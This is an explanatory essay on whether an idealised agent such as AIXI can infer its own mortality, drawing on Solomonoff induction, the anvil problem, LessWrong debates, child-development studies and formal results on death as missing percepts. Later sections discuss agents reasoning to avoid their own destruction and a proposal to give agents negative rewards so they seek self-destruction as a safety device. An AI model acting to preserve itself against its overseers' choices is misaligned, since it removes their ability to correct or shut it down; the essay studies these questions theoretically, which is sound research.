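# Learning one's own mortality from watching other physical systems break

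## Agents that model the world as separate from themselves

People learn that they are mortal mainly from the deaths of others. They have not experienced their own death, but anyone who sees other people die and counts themselves as a person can infer that they will die too. Theorists of artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine could learn about its own mortality in the same way. Suppose a robot has watched an industrial press crush ten working machines of its own make, and all ten stopped working. Would the robot conclude that it would stop working too if the press crushed it?

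In many formal theories of learning, the agent models everything outside its own thinking, and only inputs and outputs connect its thinking to that outside world. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of thing. The standard formal example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it requires infinite computation. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described it as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, and in the same passage as more a theory than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a theoretical ceiling on machine intelligence, but notes a significant gap between the theory and today's AI practice. The idealisation is useful for the question about the robot because AIXI has unlimited computing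 power, so any failure to reach a conclusion must have another cause.

### Actions, percepts and programs

At each time step, AIXI sends its environment one action, such as a motor command for a robot arm, and then receives one percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation can be a whole camera image, coded as a single very large number. The reward is also a number, and Hutter pictures a human supervisor sending it by pressing a button. AIXI learns only from its history, which is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final time step, called the horizon.

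Each of AIXI's hypotheses about the world is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts as output. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the environment is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads actions from an input tape, computes on internal tapes, and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. It must produce each percept before it reads the next action.

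One of these programs might simulate a factory floor, with a press, ten machines and a camera on a tripod, and calculate what the camera would show after each motor command. Another might print the same number forever. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of all world models to which it assigns nonzero probability. AIXI's class includes every environment that a computer could simulate, as well as environments whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below. It does not include AIXI itself, because AIXI is uncomputable. AIXItl, a computable variant, is too large to fit into its own class.

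### How AIXI learns

AIXI considers infinitely many hypotheses and weights them before seeing any evidence, using the Solomonoff prior, which dates back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple explanations are strongly favored. The number of possible bit strings doubles with each extra bit, but the halving, together with a rule that no program may be the beginning of another, keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

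AIXI learns mostly by eliminating hypotheses. When a percept arrives, it discards the programs that predicted something else and rescales the weights of the rest. Hypotheses can also assign probabilities to percepts, and these lose weight according to how unlikely they made the percept that arrived.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a robot can push a lever or wait. It gets a reward of 1 when a lamp is lit and 0 when the lamp is dark. Suppose also that there are only three programs to consider, with lengths invented to keep the numbers small.

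| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share at the start | Share after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lamp is always lit | 2 bits | 1/4 | 61.5% | 0% |
| B: the lamp is lit when the robot pushes, and otherwise dark | 3 bits | 1/8 | 30.8% | 80% |
| C: the same as B for three steps, then dark for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 7.7% | 20% |

At the first step, the robot pushes and the lamp lights. All three programs predicted this, so their shares don't change. Next, the robot waits and the lamp goes dark, which rules out A. B and C had starting weights in the ratio of four to one, so their shares are now 80% and 20%. The robot then pushes again and the lamp lights, as both remaining programs predicted, so the shares stay the same.

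B and C first disagree at the fourth step. If the robot pushes, B predicts a lit lamp and C a dark one, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. Waiting earns nothing under either program, so the robot pushes. Both programs fit the evidence so far equally well, and B has more weight only because it is two bits shorter. C is longer because it has to describe a permanent change, one for which the robot's history contains no evidence.

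The lengths of these programs in bits depend on which computer they run on, called the reference machine. A machine with a very short built-in instruction for "go dark after step three" could make C shorter than B and reverse their shares. When the task is only to predict a sequence, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. But Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it can keep affecting the behaviour of AIXI, which also acts. With a bad choice of machine, AIXI expects such heavy losses from trying anything new that it repeats one arbitrary action and never gathers the evidence that would correct this expectation.

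According to the same paper, even in ordinary conditions AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not the results of actions it doesn't take. A robot that has never stepped under a press has no experience of doing so, so its expectations about the result must come from its prior and from what it has seen happen to other things.

### How AIXI chooses

Hutter's rule for choosing an action fits on one line, though he warned in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that nobody should expect to grasp its full meaning from the line alone:

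$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the current step, m is the horizon, a is an action, e is a percept, and r is the reward contained in that percept. U is the reference machine, and q is a program of length ℓ(q).

The rightmost sum in the formula takes one full sequence of possible actions and percepts and adds up the weights of all the programs that would turn those actions into those percepts. This is the Solomonoff prior, extended to programs that take actions as input. The formula multiplies that weight by the total reward still to come. Then it works backwards from the horizon, averaging over the possible percepts and picking the best action at each step. AIXI therefore takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward across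 all programs that fit its history, with shorter programs given more weight.

### Where the boundary lies

The formula has one "max" for every time step up to the horizon. Each stands for a choice that AIXI will make at that step, and no program q can remove one. A program can predict that a choice will achieve nothing, or that the lamp will be dark whatever the agent does, but it cannot describe a world in which the agent's decision process breaks down and produces something other than the best action.

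In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define AIXI's dualism in terms of its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each possible history. AIXI's actions change with what it perceives, but the policy stays the same, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. The agent is also Cartesian in that it sends only actions to the environment and receives only percepts from it. Rob Bensinger calls this restriction a Cartesian barrier in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014). Heat, a failing power supply or a blow to the casing would directly affect the computation in a real machine, but in AIXI's models these events can matter only through the percepts they cause.

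AIXI's clean separation of agent and environment is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the typical assumption when there is a single agent.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but does not think the game is simulating the player. If the character on the screen falls into a pit, the player loses points but survives. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the same analogy in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where Alexei plays a game from outside it and Emmy lives in the world she is trying to understand. They write that AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei.

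A Cartesian agent can still know a lot about the body it operates. Suppose a wiring fault makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right one. Some program in AIXI's hypothesis class describes this mapping from actions to percepts, so AIXI can discover the fault and work around it, much as a player gets used to a controller with two buttons swapped.

AIXI can also learn to predict what happens to the ten crushed machines. Programs that model the press's physics correctly will predict pictures of wreckage, and after ten correct predictions they should have most of the weight. AIXI could then be almost certain that an eleventh machine would end up flat. But all of this is knowledge about what the camera will show. To infer its own end, AIXI would have to get from "that machine stopped" to some conclusion about its own future percepts and choices, and people argue about this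 step.

### The anvil and the argument that followed

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. He predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would each at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", according to *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. He expected this because neither can represent an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. If AIXI controlled a robot and could design its own experiments, some program that fit its history so far would predict a large reward for dropping an anvil on the case that holds its processor. No program would describe the drop as ending AIXI's ability to choose, so AIXI would not count that loss when deciding whether to drop the anvil.

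This example was never proved as a theorem. AIXI drops the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so than from any other action, and it experiments only when it expects the reward to justify it. A robot that already receives steady reward might leave the anvil where it is for reasons unrelated to death. As late as 2025, Wyeth and Hutter described their subject as the "commonly asserted" failures of AIXI, and noted that people usually assumed, without proof, that one obvious repair would also fail.

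Bensinger set out the objection in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The posts were about naturalized induction, the unsolved problem of defining learning for a reasoner that treats its own computation as a process in the world. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (2014), V_V objected that an ordinary agent can consider its own destruction by representing it as a state of the world in which its ability to gain reward is permanently damaged. Bensinger agreed, and replied that he was concentrating on AIXI to find out how far such indirect solutions could go. If some crude fix made the agent's false beliefs harmless, he said, there would be no need to give up Solomonoff's method.

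*The Problem with AIXI* followed a month later. It is a dialogue between Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and a version of Bensinger who says he is "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments, and supplying some of my own", so it is not always clear whose argument is whose. Bensinger argues that he can learn about his own mortality by watching other people die, because he can draw conclusions about a whole class of similar agents "that happens to include me", and that AIXI cannot do the same. He would replace AIXI with an agent that has bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to its own experiences.

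Readers soon applied the claim to a case similar to the robot and the press. One, cromulented, argued that an AIXI that saw its identical twin destroyed would learn nothing about death, because its own inputs would continue as before. Another, matheist, thought that several AIXItls with mirrors and access to each other's data might eventually learn about it.

Bensinger had also pointed out that humans do not drop anvils on their own heads. A commenter named Cyan replied that Cyan's children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that kind of mistake if their parents had not kept watch. Bensinger accepted the point and said that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts out without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. By that standard, the robot's ignorance of death when it is first switched on does not count against AIXI. The criticism holds only if the robot still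 has no idea of its own death after watching the tenth machine break, and after watching any number more.

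## How people infer their own mortality from the deaths of others

When Bensinger says that he can learn about his own mortality by watching other people die, he relies on an inference that he does not write out. It needs at least three premises:

1. Things of a certain kind stop working when something breaks them.
2. I am a thing of that kind.
3. My perceiving and thinking depend wholly on that thing.
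4. So breaking it would end my perceiving and thinking.

The relevant kind is human bodies for a person and machines of the same make for the robot that watched the press. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

An observer can learn the first premise by watching. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how quickly. If something has happened in all n trials, and the observer had no idea beforehand how often to expect it, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a press has crushed ten machines out of ten, the probability that it will destroy the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. After a hundred out of a hundred, the probability is about 99%. An observer who understands what a press does to a circuit board needs fewer cases, and may need none.

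But the rule is about the next machine in the series, and the robot can't learn from the ten wrecks that it belongs to the series. It could memorise an inventory of every machine in the factory, listed by serial number with everything the press will ever do to it, and still not know which serial number was its own. The missing belief is an indexical hypothesis, a belief about which part of the world is oneself rather than what the world is like. Bensinger told Cyan that AIXI can consider every way the physical world might be but not every way that AIXI might be located in it. People settle the question so early that they hardly notice it as a belief. Most children recognise themselves in a mirror by about age two.

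The premise that thinking depends wholly on the body is harder to infer from watching. Someone watching from the outside can see that a crushed machine no longer moves or responds, but must learn some other way whether it has also stopped perceiving. People who believe in an immortal soul agree that human bodies die and that they have human bodies, but they deny that their thinking depends wholly on those bodies.

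Anyone who has fainted, got drunk or woken from an anaesthetic knows that changes to the body can alter or interrupt thinking. Bensinger thinks people predict fairly well what a new drug, food or injury will do to their minds, and act accordingly. These experiences are some evidence that thinking depends on the body, but no living person has observed in their own case that it depends wholly on the body. All the interruptions ended, or the person would not be there to describe them, and a soul that used the brain as its instrument would also perform badly with a damaged one.

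Concluding that one will die may require less understanding than it seems to. Cyan admitted to not understanding what it is like not to exist, but knew that death would end Cyan's learning and acting. Cyan thought that reasoning about oneself as a physical thing could provide only this knowledge, and that an AI would need no more.

### Voltaire and Scheler

Philosophers disagreed about whether people learn that they will die by watching others die. In an article on man from the early 1770s, Voltaire wrote that humans are the only species that knows it must die, and that they know it only through experience. He thought a child brought up alone and taken to a desert island would no more suspect it than a plant or a cat would. In a letter that Oxford University Press (2018) quotes, he counted this ignorance among the advantages of animals, which "die without having any notion of death".

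A desert island presumably has fish and birds, and some of them die. If Voltaire is right that the child would still suspect nothing, then examples of death are not enough. The child would also need to believe that it is the same sort of thing as a fish or a bird, which it would normally learn from other people.

The German philosopher Max Scheler took the opposite view in an essay on death and survival, drafted between 1911 and 1916 and published posthumously in 1931. Rodríguez Duplá (2019), in *La fenomenología del morir en Max Scheler*, quotes its central claim that a man who was the only living being on Earth would still somehow know that he would die, even if he had never seen another living thing turn into a corpse.

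Rodríguez Duplá, who defends Scheler, gives a short argument for this. Past cases, however many, can only make a prediction very probable, yet people are certain that they will die, so their certainty must have another source. One objection is that people are just as certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, and that certainty comes from repetition alone. He replies that people remain convinced they will die even after reading David Hume and learning that no number of past cases can establish a universal law. But Hume's readers also still expect the sun to rise. Their conviction about death may simply result from a very large number of cases without an exception, even if those cases can't logically justify certainty.

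Scheler also proposed a source for the certainty of death. His method was phenomenology, which Guerrero Santelices and Lambert Ortiz (2020), in *Sobre la evidencia de la muerte. Reflexiones fenomenológicas*, describe as the descriptive analysis of subjective experience. According to Scheler, a living being is always immediately aware of the present, of what has just happened and of what is about to happen. As life goes on, the past takes up more of this awareness and the future less. If the process ran to its limit, there would be no future left. Scheler held that people always sense this direction, though the change is so gradual that they can hardly make it out.

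To show that the feeling exists, he proposed imagining life without it, as a process with no end. People's attitude to the future and their conduct would change enormously. Rodríguez Duplá adds that nothing would be urgent, because everything could wait until tomorrow. The thought experiment seems to show that people live with a sense of limited time, but it doesn't show how they acquired it, since someone who had learned about death only from funerals would feel the same urgency.

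Rodríguez Duplá thinks Scheler would probably have conceded that people need hearsay and past cases to turn the vague feeling into definite knowledge. That concession would bring the two positions much closer. The solitary man would have a foreboding, but he would need to know of other people's deaths to recognize that it was about his own.

Scheler's student Paul Ludwig Landsberg objected in 1936 that his teacher had described ageing and mistaken it for death, since accidents and infections also kill people who are still vigorous. Landsberg even denied that anyone dies of old age, because some outside cause, however slight, always finally kills them. He thought that seeing someone they love die teaches people both that they must die eventually and that they could die at any moment. A single death can be enough, because the person who dies stands for everyone. He called this relation symbolic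 rather than logical, and did not regard the knowledge as a generalisation from cases.

Landsberg's distinction between ageing and death matters a good deal for the robot, because a press can crush a machine that is in perfect order. Even if the robot could sense its own parts wearing out, it would still have to learn about presses from outside itself.

### What children understand, and when

Psychologists have asked children of different ages what death does. Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed this research in 1984 and identified three ideas that children have to acquire: death is irreversible, it happens to every living thing, and it ends all the functions of a living body. They concluded that most healthy children in modern industrial cities grasp all three between the ages of five and seven.

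Few children of that age have watched many people die. They generally hear about death from adults, often after a death in the family, as Rodríguez Duplá points out. The adults would defend what they say by appealing to humanity's accumulated experience. So if Voltaire was right that people know of death through experience, they rely mostly on the experience of others.

Children also pick up a simpler distinction earlier. In 2005 Clark Barrett and Tanya Behne tested three- to five-year-olds in Germany and among the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They described animals and people that were either asleep or dead, and asked whether these could still act. By age four, children in both groups judged that sleepers could act and the dead could not, although the groups' surroundings differ greatly and Shuar families hunt. Barrett and Behne suggested that humans have a built-in mechanism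 for telling the living from the dead. If they are right, even the first premise, which watching can supply, does not come simply from counting deaths.

Teaching can also help children understand death sooner. In a study published in 2003, Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons interviewed 60 preschool children aged from 3 years and 7 months to 5 years and 11 months. They taught 40 of the children how the human body keeps a person alive, gave the other 20 no lessons, and then interviewed all 60 again. The lessons improved the children's understanding of both death and the body. The comparison is imperfect because the other 20 children also missed out on the extra attention. Still, it suggests that children can learn what death does without seeing anything die, by learning what keeps a body alive, since a child who knows what the heart does has reason to think the rest of the body will stop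 when the heart stops.

None of this concerns the premise that thinking depends wholly on the body, but Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund came closer to addressing it in 2004. They had children watch a puppet show in which an alligator ate a mouse, then asked what the dead mouse could still do. In their first experiment, even four- to six-year-olds said that its bodily processes had stopped, and six- to eight-year-olds said so more consistently.

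In the second experiment, children aged 4 to 12 answered questions about the dead mouse's mental life. The youngest were as likely to say it could still think as to say it could still be hungry or thirsty, while the oldest were more likely to say it could still think. A third experiment included adults and a wider range of questions. Older children and adults tended to say that the dead still had knowledge, emotions and desires.

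Bering has explained this by the limits of imagination. People judge what a dead creature experiences by putting themselves in its place. They know what it is like not to be hungry or to see nothing, but nobody knows what it is like to have no thoughts, so when they imagine being dead, they imagine themselves still thinking. If he is right, people who know that mice die can still be misled because they have never experienced death themselves.

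Religion is the other obvious explanation. Bering, Bjorklund and Carlos Hernández Blasi repeated the puppet show in Spain in 2005 with pupils aged roughly 5 to 12 from a Catholic school and a secular school. The Catholic school's pupils were generally more likely to say that the mouse's abilities continued. But in both schools, children were more likely to say this about knowledge, desires and emotions than about hunger or sight, and older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the abilities stopped.

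In the same year, Paul Harris and Marta Giménez found the opposite trend with age. They told 7- and 11-year-olds two stories about the death of a grandparent, one in a medical setting and one in a religious setting. The older children were more likely to say that the grandparent's abilities continued after death, and the religious story made such answers more common. A child may well believe both that abilities end at death and that they continue, and answer from whichever idea the story brings to mind. Few children will think of heaven when they hear a story about an alligator eating a mouse.

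All of these studies asked about someone else. In 2014 Natalie Emmons and Deborah Kelemen instead asked children about themselves in the time before they were conceived. They interviewed 283 children between the ages of 5 and 12, some from a city in Ecuador and some from Shuar villages. Older children thought that fewer of their abilities had existed then. But in both places the children were more willing to say they had had emotions and desires than sight or hunger, which church teaching about an afterlife would not obviously explain.

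In 2021, Barrett and colleagues reported on six populations, several of them outside the West. People again judged that knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily states to continue after death. But none of the six populations' answers, taken as a whole, supported the idea that people assume by default that minds can exist apart from bodies.

Children know by about four that dead things don't act, and by about seven that death is final and comes to everyone, while some adults never accept that it ends the mind. These ages suggest, but don't establish, that people learn that bodies break before they learn that thinking depends on them. Most of these studies compared different children at each age instead of following the same ones as they grew up, and nobody has observed a child working through the premises one by one. Children's answers about a mouse or a grandparent also don't show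 what they believe about themselves.

### Why people avoid danger

Bensinger cites as a point against AIXI that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, which he attributes to their ability to generalise from other people. In the discussion of his posts on AIXI, he denied that an evolved fear of whatever threatened human ancestors could explain all of this caution.

The commenter V_V gave evolution a larger role. V_V wrote that people are born with some aversion to things like cliffs and snakes, and with a concept of being dead. They assume that being dead is bad without having experienced it. They then use induction to learn how their bodies work and what could kill them.

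Some caution certainly comes before any idea of death. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed 36 babies, aged 6 to 14 months, on a board in the middle of a large sheet of glass. On one side a patterned surface lay directly under the glass, and on the other it lay far below. All 27 babies who left the board crept onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crept over the apparent drop.

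Babies also have to learn much of this caution. Karen Adolph reported in 2000 that nine-month-olds experienced at sitting could judge fairly well how far to lean over a gap. When the same babies were crawling, which was new to them, they went straight into gaps far too wide to cross, and an experimenter had to catch them.

Experiments with monkeys show how instinct and example can combine. In the late 1980s, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka took laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes and showed them videotapes of other monkeys reacting with fear to toy snakes. The viewers became afraid of snakes. When the tapes were edited so that the same monkeys seemed to fear flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. No monkey on the tapes was harmed, so the viewers learned from others to avoid a danger without seeing what it does.

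Another commenter, Peterdjones, gave pain much of the credit, calling it an imperfect signal but one good enough to train most people out of doing suicidally stupid things. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described families in northern Pakistan in which some members had a rare inherited inability to feel pain. One boy was known for street performances in which he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at around the age of fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house. He was well past the age at which most children understand that death is final, but that understanding did not keep him safe.

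Bensinger answered that pain does not protect people from texting while driving or drinking too much. Neither pain nor instinct reliably warns people of some other dangers. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell and can kill people in their sleep. People buy alarms for it because it has killed others and they assume their own lungs work the same way. V_V's account also allows for this, since it holds that people learn the causes of death by induction. The two accounts differ over why people mind dying and whether they have to learn to mind it.

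Belief in an afterlife complicates the argument from human caution. A commenter named Houshalter observed that the vast majority of humans seem to share AIXI's supposed mistake of believing that its experience will never stop, whatever happens. V_V replied to a similar point that people who believe in souls hardly ever act on that belief, for example by dropping anvils on their heads to release their minds to a better place. When another reader pointed out that most religions forbid suicide, V_V said that the ban doesn't explain why religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall on them, go to hospital when they are ill, and spend a great deal of money and effort on staying alive. V_V concluded that, underneath the belief they profess, they also believe that death is bad, and that this second belief has more effect on what they do.

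A person can choose to wear a helmet without believing that thinking depends wholly on the brain. Someone who is sure of heaven may still wear one because they have children to bring up, or because a fractured skull hurts. The choice requires knowing that falling objects break skulls, knowing that one has a skull, and having some reason to keep it intact.

This weakens human caution as evidence against AIXI. If people who reject that last belief are about as careful as people who accept it, ordinary carefulness does not show that the belief is necessary. The belief may matter more where the danger is unlike anything the person or agent has met before. Bensinger worries that AIXI would regard the computer it runs on as just another tool. He argues that anyone experimenting on an object will take much more care if they think the object is themselves.

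### Ignorance and bias

V_V thought the main difficulty was learning by trial and error when some errors are irreversible. Such an environment is called non-ergodic, which here means that a learner cannot try everything and then return to where it started. V_V wrote that humans seem to cope through a combination of innate expectations and tutoring, and that something similar should in principle work for AIXI. One of the AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on the posts agreed with this diagnosis and said that any learner, human or otherwise, may not know that dropping an anvil on itself is a bad idea until it has done so. The babies in Adolph's experiment had no theory about the separation of mind and body, yet they would have been badly hurt if nobody had been there to catch them.

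In his exchange with Peterdjones, Bensinger answered this kind of objection by distinguishing two reasons why an agent might drop an anvil on its own head. It might be a newborn that lacks data because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, or it might be a Cartesian with a faulty prior. He illustrated the difference with AIμ, another of Hutter's ideal agents, which knows from the outset exactly how its environment works and so never errs through lack of data. AIXI doesn't start with that knowledge. Its admirers claim that it errs only when its data are inadequate, but according to Bensinger, an AIXI running on real hardware would have begun with a false assumption.

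He cared about the distinction because the remedies differ. Criticizing AIXI for starting out ignorant would be trivial, since nobody can build an agent that knows everything. But a designer might be able to remove a bias in the prior completely.

More evidence reduces ignorance, and it can also correct a bad prior, unless that prior gives the truth a probability of zero. Suppose an observer thinks the press either destroys every machine or destroys half of them at random, and starts out thinking the second idea a thousand times more likely. Each new wreck is twice as probable if the press destroys every machine, so each one doubles the odds in favour of the first idea. After ten wrecks the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about a thousand to one in its favour. If the observer had started by giving that idea a probability of zero, no number of wrecks would have raised it.

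Bensinger says that some hypotheses about AIXI itself are missing from its hypothesis class, while others are included but seem unlikely to get a reasonable share of the starting probability. People may have a milder version of the second problem. If Bering is right, they start out inclined to think that a mind can outlast its body, because they cannot imagine having no thoughts. Yet many adults come to believe that death ends everything, so their starting probability for that belief was not zero.

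The arithmetic also requires that what the observer sees be more probable under one idea than the other. Suppose that under both ideas the press destroys every other machine, and that they differ only on whether the observer's own thinking would stop. Then each wreck is equally probable under both, and the odds don't change. A person in that position can still believe that they will die, but they need some reason to think that what is true of the others is true of them.

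## Whether such an agent can represent its own end

If AIXI gave zero probability to the end of its own percepts, it could never learn to expect that end, however many other machines it saw crushed. Bensinger believed that AIXI was in this position, and wrote in his dialogue with Xia that it would be sure it could not die. He guessed that after an anvil smashed its hardware, an AIXI that had only ever seen a laboratory would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the lens was gone.

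More than ten years later, Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter on AIXI, corrected this in a comment. He wrote that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some programs run forever without producing more output. Such a program might simulate the factory floor for a thousand steps and then, before writing the next camera image, start an endless search for a whole number that is both odd and even. The program has to write each percept before it reads the next action, so the history stops at step 1,000.

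Hutter could not have excluded programs that eventually stop producing percepts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For much the same reason, no general method can separate programs that stop producing percepts from those that produce them forever. AIXI's class therefore includes hypotheses on which its percepts end as a side effect of the mathematics, not as a deliberate representation of death.

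### Silence, blackness and a symbol for death

The robot with the lever and the lamp can illustrate how a silent program affects AIXI's predictions. Program B lights the lamp whenever the robot pushes, and C does the same for three steps and leaves the lamp dark from then on. We can add a program D, which behaves like B for three steps and then never produces another percept. If D is five bits long, like C, after three steps B has two-thirds of the weight, and C and D have a sixth each.

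If the robot pushes again at the fourth step, AIXI gives a lit lamp a probability of 2/3 and a dark lamp a probability of 1/6. These add up to 5/6, and the missing 1/6 is the weight of D, which predicts neither. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that can fall short in this way, and the shortfall at a given step is the semimeasure loss. A single hypothesis can also have a loss, for example by leaving a 10% chance that no percept follows whenever the robot stands under the press.

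Bensinger's dialogue and the discussion below it contain several other ways to write an ending into a hypothesis:

| Representation | What AIXI predicts after its destruction | Already in its class? | Reward from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that falls silent | No percept | Yes | None, which counts as 0 |
| A program that halts | No percept | Only if the reference machine lets programs halt | None, which counts as 0 |
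| Semimeasure loss | No percept, with some probability | Yes | None, which counts as 0 |
| An endless fixed percept | The same image and reward at every step | Yes | Whatever reward the percept contains |
| A "DEATH" symbol that nothing else may follow | The symbol at every step | No, a designer has to add it | Whatever the designer chooses |

Programs normally write strings of 0s and 1s, and Xia proposes letting them also write 2, as a "DEATH" symbol. Bensinger objects that the label changes nothing, since AIXI could predict a 2 and then predict more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every hypothesis in which anything except "DEATH" follows "DEATH". Xia adds that one might then as well allow programs that halt, because a machine that stops supplying experiences is a good match for a body that stops computing them. Bensinger then drops the objection that AIXI could not state such a hypothesis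 and argues instead that AIXI would never find one likely.

Xia also suggests that AIXI's horizon is already equivalent to death, since AIXI does not care about any reward after that step. Bensinger answers that a programmer sets the horizon in advance, while an accident can destroy the machine at any time before it. A robot that treated its horizon as its death would wrongly think it knew when it would die.

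A reader called Armok_GoB suggested teaching AIXI that whenever its power fails, time skips ahead to the moment somebody restores it. AIXI would then expect to jump from its own destruction almost to the end of the universe, because nobody would restore the power before then. The idea relies on AIXI counting time in percepts, which means it would not notice a week with the power off.

None of these hypotheses describes a robot that survives the press with a damaged processor and makes bad choices afterwards. V_V argued that AIXI's class covers this case too, because it contains programs that respond to AIXI's next action, ignore everything AIXI does after that, and let a subroutine called AGENT choose all later actions. AIXI could then work out that dropping an anvil on AGENT now would reduce later rewards. V_V acknowledged that AGENT could only be a computable approximation of AIXI, because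 no program in the class can contain AIXI itself.

### Death as a missing percept

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the semimeasure loss literally, as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They defined death as seeing no more percepts and taking no more actions. AIXI stops acting once its percepts stop, because its policy assigns an action only to a history that ends with a percept.

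For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next. A loss of 0 means that a percept is certain to arrive, and a loss of 1 means certain death. Environments can have any pattern of losses over time. One might describe a press that kills at once, and another a slow leak that makes each step slightly more dangerous than the last.

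Martin and colleagues compared this definition with another, in which a dead agent is in a state it can never leave and receives the same percept for ever, whatever it does. They showed how to convert any environment that can stop producing percepts into one with such a state. The conversion adds a death percept, which does not occur in the original environment and has a reward of 0. Wherever the original environment has a loss of 10%, the new one produces the death percept with a probability of 10%, and after its first appearance it comes at every step. All the other probabilities stay the same, so the total is now exactly 1.

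They then proved that every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof adds up expected reward one step at a time. If the agent is alive at a given step, it has the same chance of each reward in both environments. If it is dead, it gets nothing from the original environment, which has stopped, and 0 from the new one.

Programs C and D illustrate this. After the third step, C keeps the lamp dark and the reward at 0 for ever, while D produces nothing. An agent that maximizes reward has no reason to prefer one to the other. Martin and colleagues concluded that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a way its designers would recognise. If they are right, an AIXI that expects a black screen and no more reward under the press can avoid the press just as reliably as one that expects no observations at all.

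The proof by Martin and colleagues applies to a version of AIXI that counts each reward as it arrives. Hutter's one-line formula gives weight only to programs that produce every percept up to the horizon, so it ignores any rewards that come before an early death. Suppose the horizon is ten steps away and a program outputs a reward of 1 at each of the first nine steps, then stops producing percepts. The version Martin and colleagues used counts a total reward of 9 for that program, while the one-line formula counts none.

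### When death is the better option

An agent receives a reward of 0 once its percepts stop. Suppose a robot knows exactly how its environment works, as Hutter's agent AIμ does, and has ten steps left. If it stays at its workbench, it earns 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. If it walks under the press, its percepts stop and it earns 0, so it stays at the bench.

If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the robot receives −0.4 a step at the bench, or −4 in total. Walking under the press still gives a total of 0, because no rewards arrive there to subtract from, so the robot walks under it.

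Subtracting the same amount from every reward should not change what an agent does if all its options last equally long. If the press led to ten steps of black screen with an explicit reward of 0 at each step, subtracting 1 from every reward would make that total −10, and the bench would still be the better choice. The reversal happens only because receiving no rewards has a fixed value, while the subtraction lowers the total of any option that still produces them.

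Martin and colleagues proved both results for AIμ in general. It will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative, but it will take one whenever available if all rewards are negative. They assumed that at least one action always has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make. Death is the worst possible outcome with the usual rewards between 0 and 1, and the best with rewards between −1 and 0.

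They suggested that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and might do so as soon as it was capable enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They conceded that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

AIXI starts with an untested assumption about being dead, as people do in V_V's account of human caution. It assumes that being dead is worth exactly 0. Whether that makes death something to avoid depends on the scale of the rewards, and watching other machines break would not change the assumption.

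### What AIXI learns from surviving

AIμ knows how dangerous its environment is, but AIXI has to estimate the danger, and its own survival misleads it. For any risky environment, there is a safe twin that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never falls silent. If the risky one gives 45% to a lit lamp, 45% to a dark lamp and leaves 10% unassigned, the safe one gives 50% to each. This rescaling is called Solomonoff normalisation. Whichever percept arrives, the safe twin gave it a higher probability and so gains weight relative to the risky environment. After n steps with losses L₁ to Lₙ, the odds between the two have changed as follows:

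$$\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}}\times(1-L_1)(1-L_2)\cdots(1-L_n)$$

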